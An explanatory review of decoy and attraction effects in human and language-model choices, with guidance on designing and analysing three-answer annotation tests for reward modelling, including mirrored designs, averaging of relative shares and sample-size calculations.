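Workers still showed context effects after they had experienced the jobs, but in the reverse of the usual direction. The reversal also appeared in a follow-up in which people chose between consumer goods or gambles without trying them, and the options had the same attribute values as the jobs. Numerical attributes therefore do not guarantee an attraction effect. Liu and Trueblood's simulations suggest several possible causes, including noise in how people represent the attribute values. For reward modelling, the result gives little reason to hope that practised annotators will be immune, although choosing a job that one then has to do is quite different from judging an answer meant for someone else.

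The attraction effect also occurs with real rewards. Castillo ran a controlled laboratory experiment on risky choices with higher incentives than earlier work had used, and replicated the effect, but at a smaller size.

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They identified 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on a wine app. The records did not list what was on the shelves, so they inferred each shopper's options from what other customers bought in the same shop that day. They then tested whether choices within a pair shifted when one of the two wines was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the remaining wines.

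Choices shifted towards that wine by roughly 1%, and the size of the shift depended on the shoppers' purchase histories. Nobody assigned the wines to shops at random, so other differences between shops might explain part of such a small shift. The average of several wines is also a less obvious decoy than one poor copy of the target, so a decoy among three chatbot answers could have more influence. Still, the wine data suggest that laboratory figures poorly predict the size of decoy effects when people have many options and a lot of other information.

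Kato and colleagues ran a field experiment on a Japanese platform where fans pay illustrators a monthly subscription. An illustrator might offer a basic plan for 300 yen and a plan with different rewards for 500 yen. A decoy plan would cost 1,000 yen and offer the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. The researchers randomly encouraged some illustrators to add a decoy, and report that doing so significantly increased sales.

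Higher sales are weaker evidence of a decoy effect than a change in choice shares. Fans might buy the expensive plan to support an illustrator, which would raise revenue without anyone switching to the target. The size of the increase is also uncertain. In an earlier, non-randomized comparison, Kato and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.634 for the logarithm of sales and describe it as a 0.6% increase. If they used natural logarithms, that coefficient would mean an increase of nearly 90%.

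### Why a worse option might help a better one

One explanation is that the decoy adds an easy comparison, which the target wins. Choosing between the $1.80 beer and the better $2.60 one means trading price against quality, but a $1.80 beer rated 50 is clearly better than a $1.80 beer rated 40. Huber and colleagues suggested that people who compare options in pairs might settle for the target because it wins the easiest comparison. A more recent model, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, calculates an option's strength as a weighted sum of its comparisons with the others, giving more weight to comparisons between similar options. The target's advantage over a similar decoy therefore counts heavily. This explanation fits the fact that noticing dominance matters, but on its own it does not explain why a badly spaced logo harmed the better logo it resembled.

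A second explanation is that the decoy changes how much weight people give each attribute. A $2.20 beer with a quality rating of 50 adds another price to the set, which might draw attention to price, the attribute on which the $1.80 target beats its competitor. Kato and colleagues describe a related proposal by Ariely and Wallsten, in which people give more weight to the attributes on which the target beats the decoy. Both versions predict that the $2.20 decoy will help the target, but decoys of this kind gave the smallest gain in 1982, 4 points, which was not significant. The target beats the $1.80 decoy rated 40 on quality, so Ariely and Wallsten's proposal predicts that this decoy will make people care more about quality, which would favour the competitor. Yet decoys of this kind raised the target's share by 13 points.

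The range explanation accounts for those 13 points differently. Without the decoy, the two beers' quality ratings run from 50 to 70, so the competitor's 20-point advantage covers the whole range. A decoy rated 40 extends the range to 30 points, so the same advantage covers only two thirds of it and may seem smaller. If so, a decoy rated 30 should work better still, because the advantage would cover only half the range, but Huber and colleagues found no such difference between moderate and extreme decoys. Heath and Chatterjee's meta-analysis did find range effects, while Castillo found one that worked against the attraction effect, so the evidence conflicts.

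People may also treat the set of options as evidence about what is popular. Huber and colleagues suggested that someone who hasn't yet noticed that the decoy is inferior may take its presence as a sign that this kind of product is popular. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for this idea in tests with beer, cars and television sets. Perceived popularity was one of seven variables that together explained much of the effect, along with people's knowledge of the product, their involvement in the task and how similar they found the target and the decoy. An annotator who sees two long answers and one short one might likewise conclude that good answers should be long. Such an inference can be reasonable, and it doesn't require comparing numbers.

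### From products to written answers

None of these experiments asked people to compare chatbot answers, so any prediction for annotators is an inference. The effect should be weaker for written answers, because they have no ratings to compare and the reader has to find the decoy's fault. Answers also differ in many ways, including accuracy, detail, tone and format, and Huber and colleagues expected extra attributes to make dominance harder to recognize. They added that people might still notice the range of an attribute in a quick scan. A decoy could therefore influence judgments of length even if annotators never worked out exactly how it was worse.

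Reading long answers could weaken or strengthen the attraction effect. Kato and colleagues review several studies in which careful, analytical thinking reduced the effect and quick, intuitive choice strengthened it. An annotator who reads every answer closely might therefore resist a decoy, but one who is tired after a hundred long answers might choose whichever answer is easiest to justify. Some of the evidence on tiredness comes from experiments that first drained people's concentration with a demanding task, and such experiments have a poor replication record.

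The decoy effect seems most likely when two answers are close variants, the difference between them is obvious at a glance, and annotators have no strong preference between the target and the competitor. If the competitor contains an obvious factual error, for example, most annotators will reject it with or without a decoy. Even in favourable cases, a shift of a few points seems a safer guess than the 20 or more seen with oil bottles. Annotators might also move away from the target, so a test needs to detect shifts in both directions.

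## Do AI judges and annotators of AI responses show them?

Language models have shown decoy effects when choosing between products or job candidates, though not consistently. AI judges also change their ranking of two chatbot answers when a third answer changes, but the published results don't show whether the change favours the answer the third one resembles. No published experiment appears to have placed a designed decoy among chatbot answers and recorded which answer people chose.

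### Language models choosing products and job candidates

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted the 1982 experiment for language models. Some prompts offered two frying pans, phones, cars or properties with different prices and quality ratings. Others added a decoy with a worse price than the target, a worse rating or both. The researchers used every order of the options. Their bias score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it. A positive score means a violation of regularity, so the score can miss weaker decoy effects.

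The main comparison was between models before and after instruction tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on instructions paired with good responses.

| Model | Training | Score when the target is the expensive option | Score when the target is the cheap option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Pretrained | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 |
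| T5 | Pretrained | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | Pretrained | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces cognitive biases or amplifies existing ones. Only three of the tuned models' eight decoy scores are positive, so the decoy scores support this conclusion less clearly than the results for two other biases do.

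Some of the negative scores have little to do with the products. The pretrained DaVinci model almost always chose whichever option came last. Averaged over all orders, a model that does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores −0.17 whatever the products are. Part of the rise from DaVinci to DaVinci-003 may therefore only reflect that the later model no longer chose by position. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 for a different reason. Without a decoy, it chose the target, the expensive product, nearly every time, so the target's share could hardly rise. When the researchers added an even more expensive decoy, the model sometimes chose that instead.

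GPT-4 had the highest score in the study, 0.38, when the target was the expensive option, but only 0.05 when it was the cheap one. Because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, its prompts included an unrelated example of a choice. All these models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to the judges developers use today.

Results were more consistent when models chose between job candidates. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters and found a significant attraction effect in both models. The effect persisted when the prompt warned against decoys, and irrelevant details such as the decoy's gender strengthened it.

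*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation in Automated Decision-Making Tasks* (He and Liu, 2025) reports that six biases, including the decoy effect, were prevalent in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models. However, some of the values listed for its phone prompts would make the supposed decoy better than the target in one respect. For example, the decoy could cost $600 when the other phones cost $800, or have a 3,500 mAh battery when the target's was 3,000 mAh. An LLM that chose such a decoy might be making a sensible trade-off.

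More recent experiments use shopping agents, which are language models that operate a web page for a user. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by its co-author Kevin Bösch as showing that the decoy effect carries over to such agents, but does not give the size of the effect. The 2026 experiment tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 21,600 purchases in a simulated grocery shop, but it included no decoys.

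With reasoning switched off, making a product the default multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 12, and a social-influence cue multiplied them by about 28. With reasoning set to high, the default's effect fell to about 6 and the social-influence cue's effect rose to about 50. The experiment cannot show whether more reasoning would weaken or strengthen a decoy effect, but it gives developers no reason to assume that a judge that reasons at length will be unaffected by the other options.

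Even a reliable effect with products might not extend to chatbot answers. Itzhak and colleagues' prompts described every option with a price and a quality rating, and people also show the attraction effect most often when options are described numerically. Itzhak and colleagues also suggest that models may have picked up such biases from similar questions in their training data. Unlike a choice between two phones with prices and ratings, a choice between two explanations of a temperature formula does not closely resemble the published experiments.

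### AI judges ranking chatbot answers

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3 models as judges of real chatbot answers. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a public data set with several language-model answers to each prompt. Each judge ranked answers A, B and C, and then ranked A, B and D. The table shows the percentage of times the order of A and B reversed when the models judged overall quality and how well the answers followed instructions.

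| Judge | Criterion | Reversals, C or D shown last | Reversals, C or D shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Overall quality | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction-following | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Overall quality | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Instruction-following | 6.0% | 11.0% |

A and B kept the same order in both queries, so swapping their positions cannot have caused the reversals. Tripathi and colleagues interpret the reversals as violations of IIA. The test cannot detect violations of regularity, because it replaces one third answer with another and never compares either set with A and B alone.

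The paper's best-known result comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers rewrote a losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style. The judges' pairwise preferences flipped about 35% of the time, compared with 9% when the judges scored each answer separately. This shows that style influences judges, but it isn't a context effect, because one of the answers changed.

### Reversals and random variation

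To interpret a reversal rate, a developer needs to know how often the same judge contradicts itself when it sees an identical query twice. Suppose a judge ranks A above B with probability $p$, whatever the third answer is. Two independent queries then disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 0.944, the result is 10.5%, the same as the smaller judge's rate for overall quality, even though C and D have no influence. A judge that always gave the same answer on 79% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 21% would also give 10.5%. Tripathi and colleagues report no reversal rate for repeated queries alongside these results, so random variation could explain some or all of the reversals.

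In their pairwise test, they looked for cases in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. For overall quality, this happened in 10.8% of cases with the smaller model and 7.6% with the larger one, close to the reversal rates when the changed answer came last. Both results could come from answers of nearly equal quality, which a judge might rank either way.

Random variation is a weaker explanation for the effect of the changed answer's position. Showing C or D first raised the reversal rate for overall quality by more than six percentage points for both judges. If the judges' random variation was the same in both layouts, it cannot account for the increase. Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so the changed answer can affect how the model processes A and B only if it comes first, though it can affect the ranking in either position. This could make the judges more sensitive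 to the changed answer when it comes first. Alternatively, their rankings may be less stable in that layout, which repeating the queries would test.

Developers can remove most random variation by setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always produces its most probable output. But a judge that gives A a 51% chance and B a 49% chance will then always put A first, and a trivial change to the prompt could reverse the order. A useful control would therefore also measure reversals after a harmless change, such as rewording C without altering its quality.

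In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five language models, at a temperature of zero, to rank the four possible answers to each of 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions. They then removed one answer, asked again, and scored the similarity of the two rankings of the remaining answers out of 100. When they removed a wrong answer, GPT-4o's scores were about 80 and Llama 3 70B's were about 66. The scores fell to 66 and 50 when they removed the correct answer.

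The larger drop after removing the correct answer could occur without a context effect. When the correct answer is present, it usually comes first in both rankings, so they agree at least on that. Without it, the models have to rank three wrong answers and may have little basis for putting one above another. Zhao and colleagues give no chance baseline for this test, but under their formula, two random orderings of three answers would have an average similarity of about 67 if each edit inserts or deletes one answer. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for judging how consistent a model is.

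Another of their tests kept all four answers but asked the models to list the worst one first instead of the best. Once reversed, the new list fully matched the original ranking for 45% of questions with GPT-4o and between 28% and 34% with the other models. GPT-4o still named the same top answer 85% of the time. The options were identical in both conditions, so the changes came from the wording of the task. If a new instruction can change this many rankings, a change after removing an option does not by itself show that the option had any influence.

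### Reversals and direction

Even if reversals were far more common than random variation could explain, they would show only that the judge is sensitive to the choice set. A decoy effect also has a predicted direction. Suppose adding a worse version of A changes the order of A and B in 10 of 100 queries. If eight of the changes favour A and two favour B, A gains six wins overall, which is evidence of a decoy effect. If five favour each answer, A gains none, and the same 10% reversal rate is not evidence of a decoy effect.

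Tripathi and colleagues' reversal rates combine changes in both directions. They took the answers from an existing data set and did not design C or D as a worse version of A or B. Some of the answers may have happened to be decoys and others good alternatives, so averaging over them could hide an attraction effect in some prompts and a similarity effect in others.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured both random variation and the direction of the change. It studied Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a list. The options were category labels for short texts, such as customers' requests to a bank. This task is closer to AI judging than choosing a phone is, but it still did not involve judging answers. A was the correct label, and B was the wrong label that Jev considered most probable.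 The researchers registered their predictions in advance, added a third label and measured the change in the log-odds of A against B.

They ran each set of options twice to estimate the noise. For every text, they calculated

$$y=(\Delta L)^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the change in log-odds after adding the third label, and $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the differences between the two runs with three and two labels. Squaring treats shifts in both directions alike, and the subtracted term removes the amount that noise adds on average. The halving is necessary because the difference between two runs has twice the variance of a single run.

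The remaining shifts were typically 0.20 to 0.52 in log-odds, while the noise was 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.20 would move an even split to about 55–45. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, caused a shift of at least 0.20. Asking up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions in the same request had almost no effect on the answer.

When the added label resembled B, it took probability from B and moved the log-odds towards A by an average of 0.10. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of what attraction predicts. The pattern was clearer when the added label paraphrased B's. A's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, and the paraphrase took most of its 12.4% from B. Luce's rule would have predicted about 49% for A.

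These results do not rule out an attraction effect with a true decoy, because B was already wrong and a label similar to B was not necessarily a worse choice. Labels resembling A were closer to decoys, because A was correct and the researchers removed any added label that a reviewer considered a plausible answer. These labels had no detectable effect on the odds of A against B when listed last. When listed first, they raised the log-odds of A against B by 0.10, consistent with a decoy effect. However, labels resembling B, also listed first, raised the same log-odds by 0.18, so the increase may reflect a general shift towards the correct answer.

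Rajput and colleagues also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by listing all the labels in a prompt and reading the probability it gave to each. Adding one label shifted the model's log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, far more than Jev's, and identical runs gave identical results. An AI judge that reads several answers in one prompt works similarly, so its choices could depend heavily on the set of answers without showing a decoy effect.

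### People judging chatbot answers

The closest experiment with people used search results. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) asked crowdworkers and language models to rate the credibility of medical search results, some of which appeared with a decoy. Both groups showed a decoy effect, but it was more widespread among the language models.

Their experiment is more relevant to annotation than a choice of beer because it involved text and a realistic judgment. But rating a search result's credibility differs from choosing the better of two answers, where annotators may also care about clarity, length and tone. Because the experiment used ratings, it suggests that asking annotators to score each answer instead of picking a favourite may not remove a decoy's influence if they can see several answers at once.

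The difference between the two groups is a reason not to use AI judges as stand-ins for human annotators. A developer could find a strong decoy effect in an AI judge and none in the people it replaces, or the reverse, since AI judges and people may notice different faults in a decoy. An experiment with people would need to use the kinds of answers annotators normally compare.

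## How should three-option queries be arranged and analysed?

A developer can look for a decoy effect with a pair–triple design, which shows some annotators two answers and others the same two plus a decoy. In the mirrored design, everyone sees three answers, but the decoy is a worse copy of one answer for half the annotators and of the other answer for the rest. The mirrored design needs about a quarter as many judgments to detect a shift of a given size, and the number of answers shown cannot distort the result.

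In the examples below, A is the good long Fahrenheit answer and B is the short one. $D_A$ is the padded copy of A. $D_B$ is a flawed copy of B. It is a single line, as short as B, but its method of subtracting 30 and halving the result is only roughly right.

### The pair–triple design

The developer randomly assigns each annotator to see either {A, B} or {A, B, $D_A$}, asks for the best answer, and compares A's share in the two groups. Suppose annotators split 50/50 on the pair and 57/40/3 on the triple. A's share has risen from 50% to 57%, which violates regularity. Among annotators who chose A or B, A's share has risen from 50% to 57/97, or 58.8%, which violates IIA.

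Huber and colleagues used this design in 1982, and it tests regularity directly. But annotators who see the decoy also have more to read, so they might skim and favour whichever answer looks most thorough. If that answer is A, it would gain from any third answer, even one that resembled neither A nor B.

A comparison with the pair can make the effect of adding any third option look like an effect of similarity. In an experiment by Rajput and colleagues on bank customers' requests, adding a label similar to the correct one changed Jev's top choice for 5.3% of texts, while adding a label from an unrelated subject changed it for 5.6%.

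*Attract the best*, a study of food choices, tries to correct for the different set sizes by excluding people who chose the decoy. Among the remaining choices, the target's share rose from 52.5% to 76.0% for unhealthy products and fell from 53.4% to 42.0% for healthy ones. Excluding decoy choices corrects for the choices the decoy takes, but not for any change in how people choose when there are three products. The fall among healthy products could therefore reflect the particular decoy or the larger set. A group shown the two original products and an unrelated third one would help separate these explanations.

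### The mirrored design

The developer randomly assigns annotators to {A, B, $D_A$} or {A, B, $D_B$}. A is the target in the first triple and the competitor in the second. Both groups read three answers, so any general effect of adding a third answer should be similar in both.

Suppose adding any third answer makes annotators skim and favour A. Both triples might then split 57/40/3 between A, B and the decoy. A's share is the same with either decoy, so the mirrored design correctly shows no decoy effect. Comparing the pair with either triple would show a seven-point gain for A. That gain is still a context effect, and a developer who wants to know how pairwise labels differ from three-way labels needs to include the pair query to detect it.

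If the decoys are responsible, the results should reverse when the decoy changes:

| Answers shown | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, $D_A$ | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| A, B, $D_B$ | 40% | 57% | 3% |

According to Katsimpokis and colleagues, Wedell introduced the design in 1991 to make the attraction effect easier to detect. They also cite a meta-analysis that found larger compromise effects when studies compared two triples than when they compared a pair with a triple.

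The mirrored design requires two good decoys instead of one, and it cannot show which of them caused a difference. If A gets 57% in one triple and 40% in the other, $D_A$ may have helped A, $D_B$ may have helped B, or both. Heath and Chatterjee found that decoys helped higher-quality brands more, so an effect in only one triple is a real possibility. Adding a smaller group that sees only A and B would help show which decoy had an effect. Hasan and colleagues included such a group in their apartment experiment, where 297 of the 2,293 participants saw pairs.

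### Testing regularity without showing the pair

The mirrored design can test regularity even if no annotator sees A and B alone. Regularity requires

$$P(A\mid A,B,D_A)\le P(A\mid A,B)$$

and

$$P(B\mid A,B,D_B)\le P(B\mid A,B).$$

The two probabilities on the right are the shares of A and B in the same pair, so they add up to 1. Adding the inequalities therefore gives

$$P(A\mid A,B,D_A)+P(B\mid A,B,D_B)\le 1.$$

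In the example, the sum is 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14, so regularity fails. Whatever the pair's true split is, at least one answer must have gained from its decoy. By the same argument, regularity requires the competitors' shares to add up to no more than 1. A larger sum would mean that the decoys had pushed annotators away from the answers they resemble, but here the sum is 0.80.

Katsimpokis and colleagues divide these sums by two and call the results the absolute choice shares of the target and the competitor. A share above 50% for either violates regularity, but regularity can also fail when both shares are below 50%. For example, suppose the pair splits 50/50, A gets 60% with its decoy and B gets 38% with its own. A's share has risen by ten points, which violates regularity, but the target's sum is only 0.98, which gives an absolute share of 49%. The pair–triple design would have revealed the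 violation.

IIA makes the stricter prediction that A's share relative to B, $A/(A+B)$, is the same in both triples. In the example it is 57/97 = 58.8% with $D_A$ and 40/97 = 41.2% with $D_B$, so IIA also fails. The target's relative share, averaged over the two triples, is 58.8%, whereas IIA predicts 50%.

With 400 independent judgments per triple, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.07 to 1.21 for the regularity sum and about 11 to 25 points for the 17.5-point difference in A's relative share. If the rules held, the sum would be at most 1 and the difference would be 0. Both intervals lie above these values, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either violation.

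The tests can disagree when more people choose the decoy. Splits of 48/40/12 and 40/48/12 violate IIA but satisfy regularity, because the targets' shares add up to only 0.96. When the decoy takes only 3% of choices, the tests agree much more closely. Regularity then allows an average relative share of at most 0.50/0.97, or 51.5%, so any larger value violates both rules.

In a real example, *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* (Molter, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 40 people chose from mirrored triples of gambles. Each gamble had a chance of paying a stated sum. The target, competitor and decoy received 60%, 39% and 1% of choices in one kind of triple, and 53%, 45% and 2% in the other. The targets' shares add up to 1.13, and their relative shares are 60.6% and 54.1%, so these averages violate both rules. In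 the same experiment's compromise triples, the targets received only 46% and 32% of choices. Those shares add up to 0.78, which gives no evidence against regularity. The targets' relative shares averaged about 53%, with an interval that included 50%.

### The trap in averaging relative shares

Suppose 50 annotators judge each triple and split like this:

| Answers shown | A | B | Decoy | Target's relative share |
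|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, $D_A$ | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30/50 = 60% |
| A, B, $D_B$ | 15 | 10 | 25 | 10/25 = 40% |

A beats B by 3 to 2 in both triples, so IIA holds exactly. The average of the target's two relative shares is 50%, which correctly shows no decoy effect. But a developer who pooled the counts before dividing would get (30 + 10)/(50 + 25), or 53%, and would report a small decoy effect that does not exist. Pooling gives more weight to the triple in which more people chose A or B, and here the target in that triple is A, the more popular answer.

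Katsimpokis and colleagues use the same numbers of target and competitor choices in their example. They found that many studies had pooled the counts. In their simulations, pooling could create an effect where none existed or hide a real one, and the error grew as the two totals became more unequal. Averaging the two relative shares avoided this bias.

They then reanalysed five published data sets for three context effects each. The two methods disagreed in four of the 15 cases, all involving the compromise or similarity effect. The methods always agreed on the attraction effect, because few people chose the dominated decoys and the totals were nearly equal. Pooling is therefore riskiest when many people choose the supposed decoy. A developer may not know in advance whether they will, so averaging the two shares is safer.

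Their Bayesian test of IIA also handles repeated choices by the same person. It gives each participant a separate probability of choosing the target over the competitor in each triple, drawn from group distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. IIA implies $\mu_1+\mu_2=1$, so the researchers fit one model with that restriction and one without it. They compare the two with a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are under one model than the other. A factor of 3 or more in favour of the restricted model counts as at least moderate evidence of no effect, whereas a non-significant p-value might only mean that the sample was too small.

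To test regularity, the researchers model all three shares, including the decoy's, and check whether the target's average absolute share exceeds 50%. This test and the test of IIA led to different conclusions in an experiment in which people picked the largest of three rectangles. The 95% interval for the target's relative share was 50.6% to 55.6%, which is evidence against IIA. The interval for its absolute share was 48.2% to 52.6%, so the data did not show a violation of regularity. The researchers also reanalysed one of the published repulsion effects and found that it disappeared when they used absolute shares.

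### How many judgments?

Sample-size calculations usually aim for 5% significance and 80% power. If there is no effect, the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty, and if the effect has the expected size, the test detects it four times in five. For two groups with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and average $\bar p$, each group needs approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

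independent choices. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the significance level and the power. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.49875/0.0025, or about 1,560 choices per group.

| Shift from a 50% baseline | Choices per group, pair–triple | Choices per group, mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 98 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 390 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 9,800 |

The mirrored column assumes that each decoy helps its own target by the same amount. A five-point shift puts A at 55% in one triple and 45% in the other, so the groups differ by ten points instead of five. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so it falls to a quarter. This advantage disappears if only one decoy works.

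These figures count only choices of A or B, so if the decoy takes 3% of choices, the required sample rises from 390 to about 400. Choices of the decoy affect the regularity test more, because they also lower the two shares that must sum to more than 1. With a five-point shift in relative share each way and 3% of choices going to the decoy, each target gets about 53.4% of all choices. The shares then sum to only 1.067, and the test needs about 870 choices per group. A sample large enough to detect a violation of IIA can therefore easily be too small to detect the accompanying violation of regularity.

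Testing several conditions also raises the number of choices needed. Hasan and colleagues planned for about 900 choices in each of 24 conditions to detect a relative share of 58% with 95% power. They divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 24 to limit false alarms across the tests. A single test with 80% power would have needed about 300 choices in total. A developer who wants separate results for coding, medical and creative prompts faces a similar increase.

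### Repeated judgments by the same annotator

An annotator who judges 20 triples provides less information than 20 annotators who judge one each, because people differ in how they respond to decoys. In one experiment from *Attraction to similar options*, people chose the target 52% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven of the 38 people had rates significantly different from 50%, and two of those seven chose the target less than half the time.

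The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgments by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of judgments per annotator and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. Molter and colleagues provide enough detail for a rough estimate of $\rho$. Their participants' relative shares averaged 56%, and the reported effect size implies that individuals varied around this by about 12 percentage points. After subtracting the variation expected from chance in 96 choices, about 11 points remain, which gives a correlation of 0.11²/0.25, or about 0.05. With 20 judgments per annotator, the multiplier is 1.95, so 390 judgments per group become 760. Annotators of chatbot answers may vary more or less than people choosing gambles, so a developer should estimate the correlation in a pilot.

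Judgments of the same prompt are also correlated, so many prompts with a few judgments each are better than a few prompts with many. Four hundred judgments of one pair of Fahrenheit answers would give a precise estimate for that pair but almost no information about other prompts. Rajput and colleagues averaged each text's results across repeated runs and different orders, then computed confidence intervals by resampling whole texts instead of individual calls. The same approach suits AI judges, because a hundred responses from one judge to the same prompt are not a hundred independent observations.

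### Assigning prompts to annotators

Researchers disagree about whether each participant should see every condition. *Influence of Visual Coding Based on Attraction Effect on Human–Computer Interface* notes that some use a separate group for each condition to prevent people from remembering earlier choices, while others show everyone both conditions to reduce the influence of individual differences.

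Annotation can largely avoid this trade-off because there are many prompts. Each annotator can see $D_A$ with half the prompts and $D_B$ with the other half, without seeing any prompt twice. If A is the longer answer, an annotator who always likes long answers then chooses it in both conditions, so this habit largely cancels out. If the same person saw only triples containing $D_A$, the habit would look like susceptibility to the decoy and would raise the correlation between that person's judgments. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 judgments per annotator would give a multiplier of 4.8, raising 390 to about 1,870.

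For each prompt, the developer should randomly assign which decoy each annotator sees. If the developer used $D_A$ in the first week and $D_B$ in the second, any change in the workforce or the instructions could produce a difference between the two decoy conditions.

People may also learn to spot decoys. Hasan and colleagues gave each participant only 12 choices and separated the two halves of the experiment with ten questions about state capitals. In an annotation project, ordinary tasks can separate the test queries. Some of these tasks should also involve three answers, so that annotators can't recognise a test just by seeing three answers.

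### Choosing near-tied pairs

Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, repeat Huber and colleagues' warning that a strong prior preference can weaken the effect. Pairs with nearly equal choice shares also make a shift easier to detect. A shift of 0.2 in log-odds moves a 50% share to 55%, but a 90% share only to 91.7%. To detect this shift, the pair–triple design needs about 1,560 choices per group when the starting share is 50% and about 4,700 when it is 90%.

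Annotators may split evenly between two answers because half strongly prefer long answers and half short ones, in which case a decoy might sway hardly anyone. Molter and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the payoffs for each participant until the gambles were about equally attractive to that person. Developers cannot adjust written answers so precisely, but they can ask annotators in an earlier round how strong each preference is and keep the pairs that most annotators call close.

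The developer should collect new judgments of each pair at the same time as the triples, rather than use that earlier round as the baseline for comparing them. If the developer selects pairs because five out of ten annotators chose A, some of those pairs will have true shares of 40% or 60% and will look tied only by luck. In a new sample, their shares will differ from 50% even without a decoy. The mirrored tests don't depend on an exact tie, because both IIA and the regularity inequality apply whatever the true split is.

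### Randomising positions and labels

Three answers can be shown in six orders. Hasan and colleagues found that the target's average share relative to the competitor was 66% when the order was decoy, target, competitor, and 56% when it was target, competitor, decoy. An experiment that used only one order could therefore greatly overstate or understate the average effect.

AI judges also have position biases. The judge in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) favoured the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into one between 56–44 and 62–38. It also slightly favoured the answer labelled A, whatever its position. By contrast, in the three-product experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), listing a product first reduced its chance of selection by an estimated 16 to 37 percentage points across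 six language models. The direction of the bias varies with the model and the task, so a developer cannot rely on a standard correction.

If both triples use all six orders equally often, a constant preference for one position can't create a difference between them, but individual judgments can still be inconsistent. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, two orders and two ways of labelling gave four versions of each comparison, and all four favoured the same side only 54–55% of the time. The developer should therefore record the order and labels of every query. Four of the six orders put the target next to its decoy and two separate them, so a planned comparison between these groups would show whether opposite effects are cancelling out.

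### Fixing the direction in advance

With three answers, two decoys, six orders and several kinds of prompt, a developer who looks at enough subsets will probably find an apparent effect in one of them. To limit this, the developer can pre-register the main test, the sample size and the rules for excluding annotators before collecting data. Rajput and colleagues also pre-registered which direction would count as similarity and which as attraction, so they could not reinterpret the similarity effect they found.

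Predicting attraction in advance would justify a one-sided test, which reduces the judgments needed per group from 390 to about 310. But it would treat a strong repulsion effect as no effect. Several experiments with people have found repulsion, so the saving is probably not worth it.

Exclusion rules need similar care. Hasan and colleagues repeated their analysis without participants who had chosen the decoy more than three times in 12. In a pair–triple design, such a rule would remove careless annotators only from the group that sees triples, because those who see pairs have no decoy to choose. In the mirrored design, the rule applies to both groups, though it could still remove more people from one group if the decoys are unequal.

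### How much of the labelling budget?

No standard figure exists for the share of a labelling budget to spend on decoy tests. A developer can choose one by deciding how large a shift would have to be to change how they collect data or fit the reward model. Suppose that shift is five points each way, each annotator judges 20 triples, and four annotators judge each prompt. If the correlation is 0.05 both between judgments by the same annotator and between judgments of the same prompt, the required sample size is multiplied by about 1 + 19 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.05, or 2.1. Allowing for 3% of choices going to decoys, the test needs about 850 triples per group, which a cautious developer might round up to 900.

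If reading three answers takes one and a half times as long as reading two, those 1,800 triples take as long as 2,700 ordinary comparisons. That is about 5% of a project with 50,000 comparisons, which seems a reasonable upper limit for a first test, but more than half of a project with 5,000. A test for ten-point shifts would take about 13% of the smaller project, so small projects should probably look only for large effects. Under the same assumptions, detecting a one-point shift would require the equivalent of more than 60,000 ordinary comparisons, which few developers could justify.

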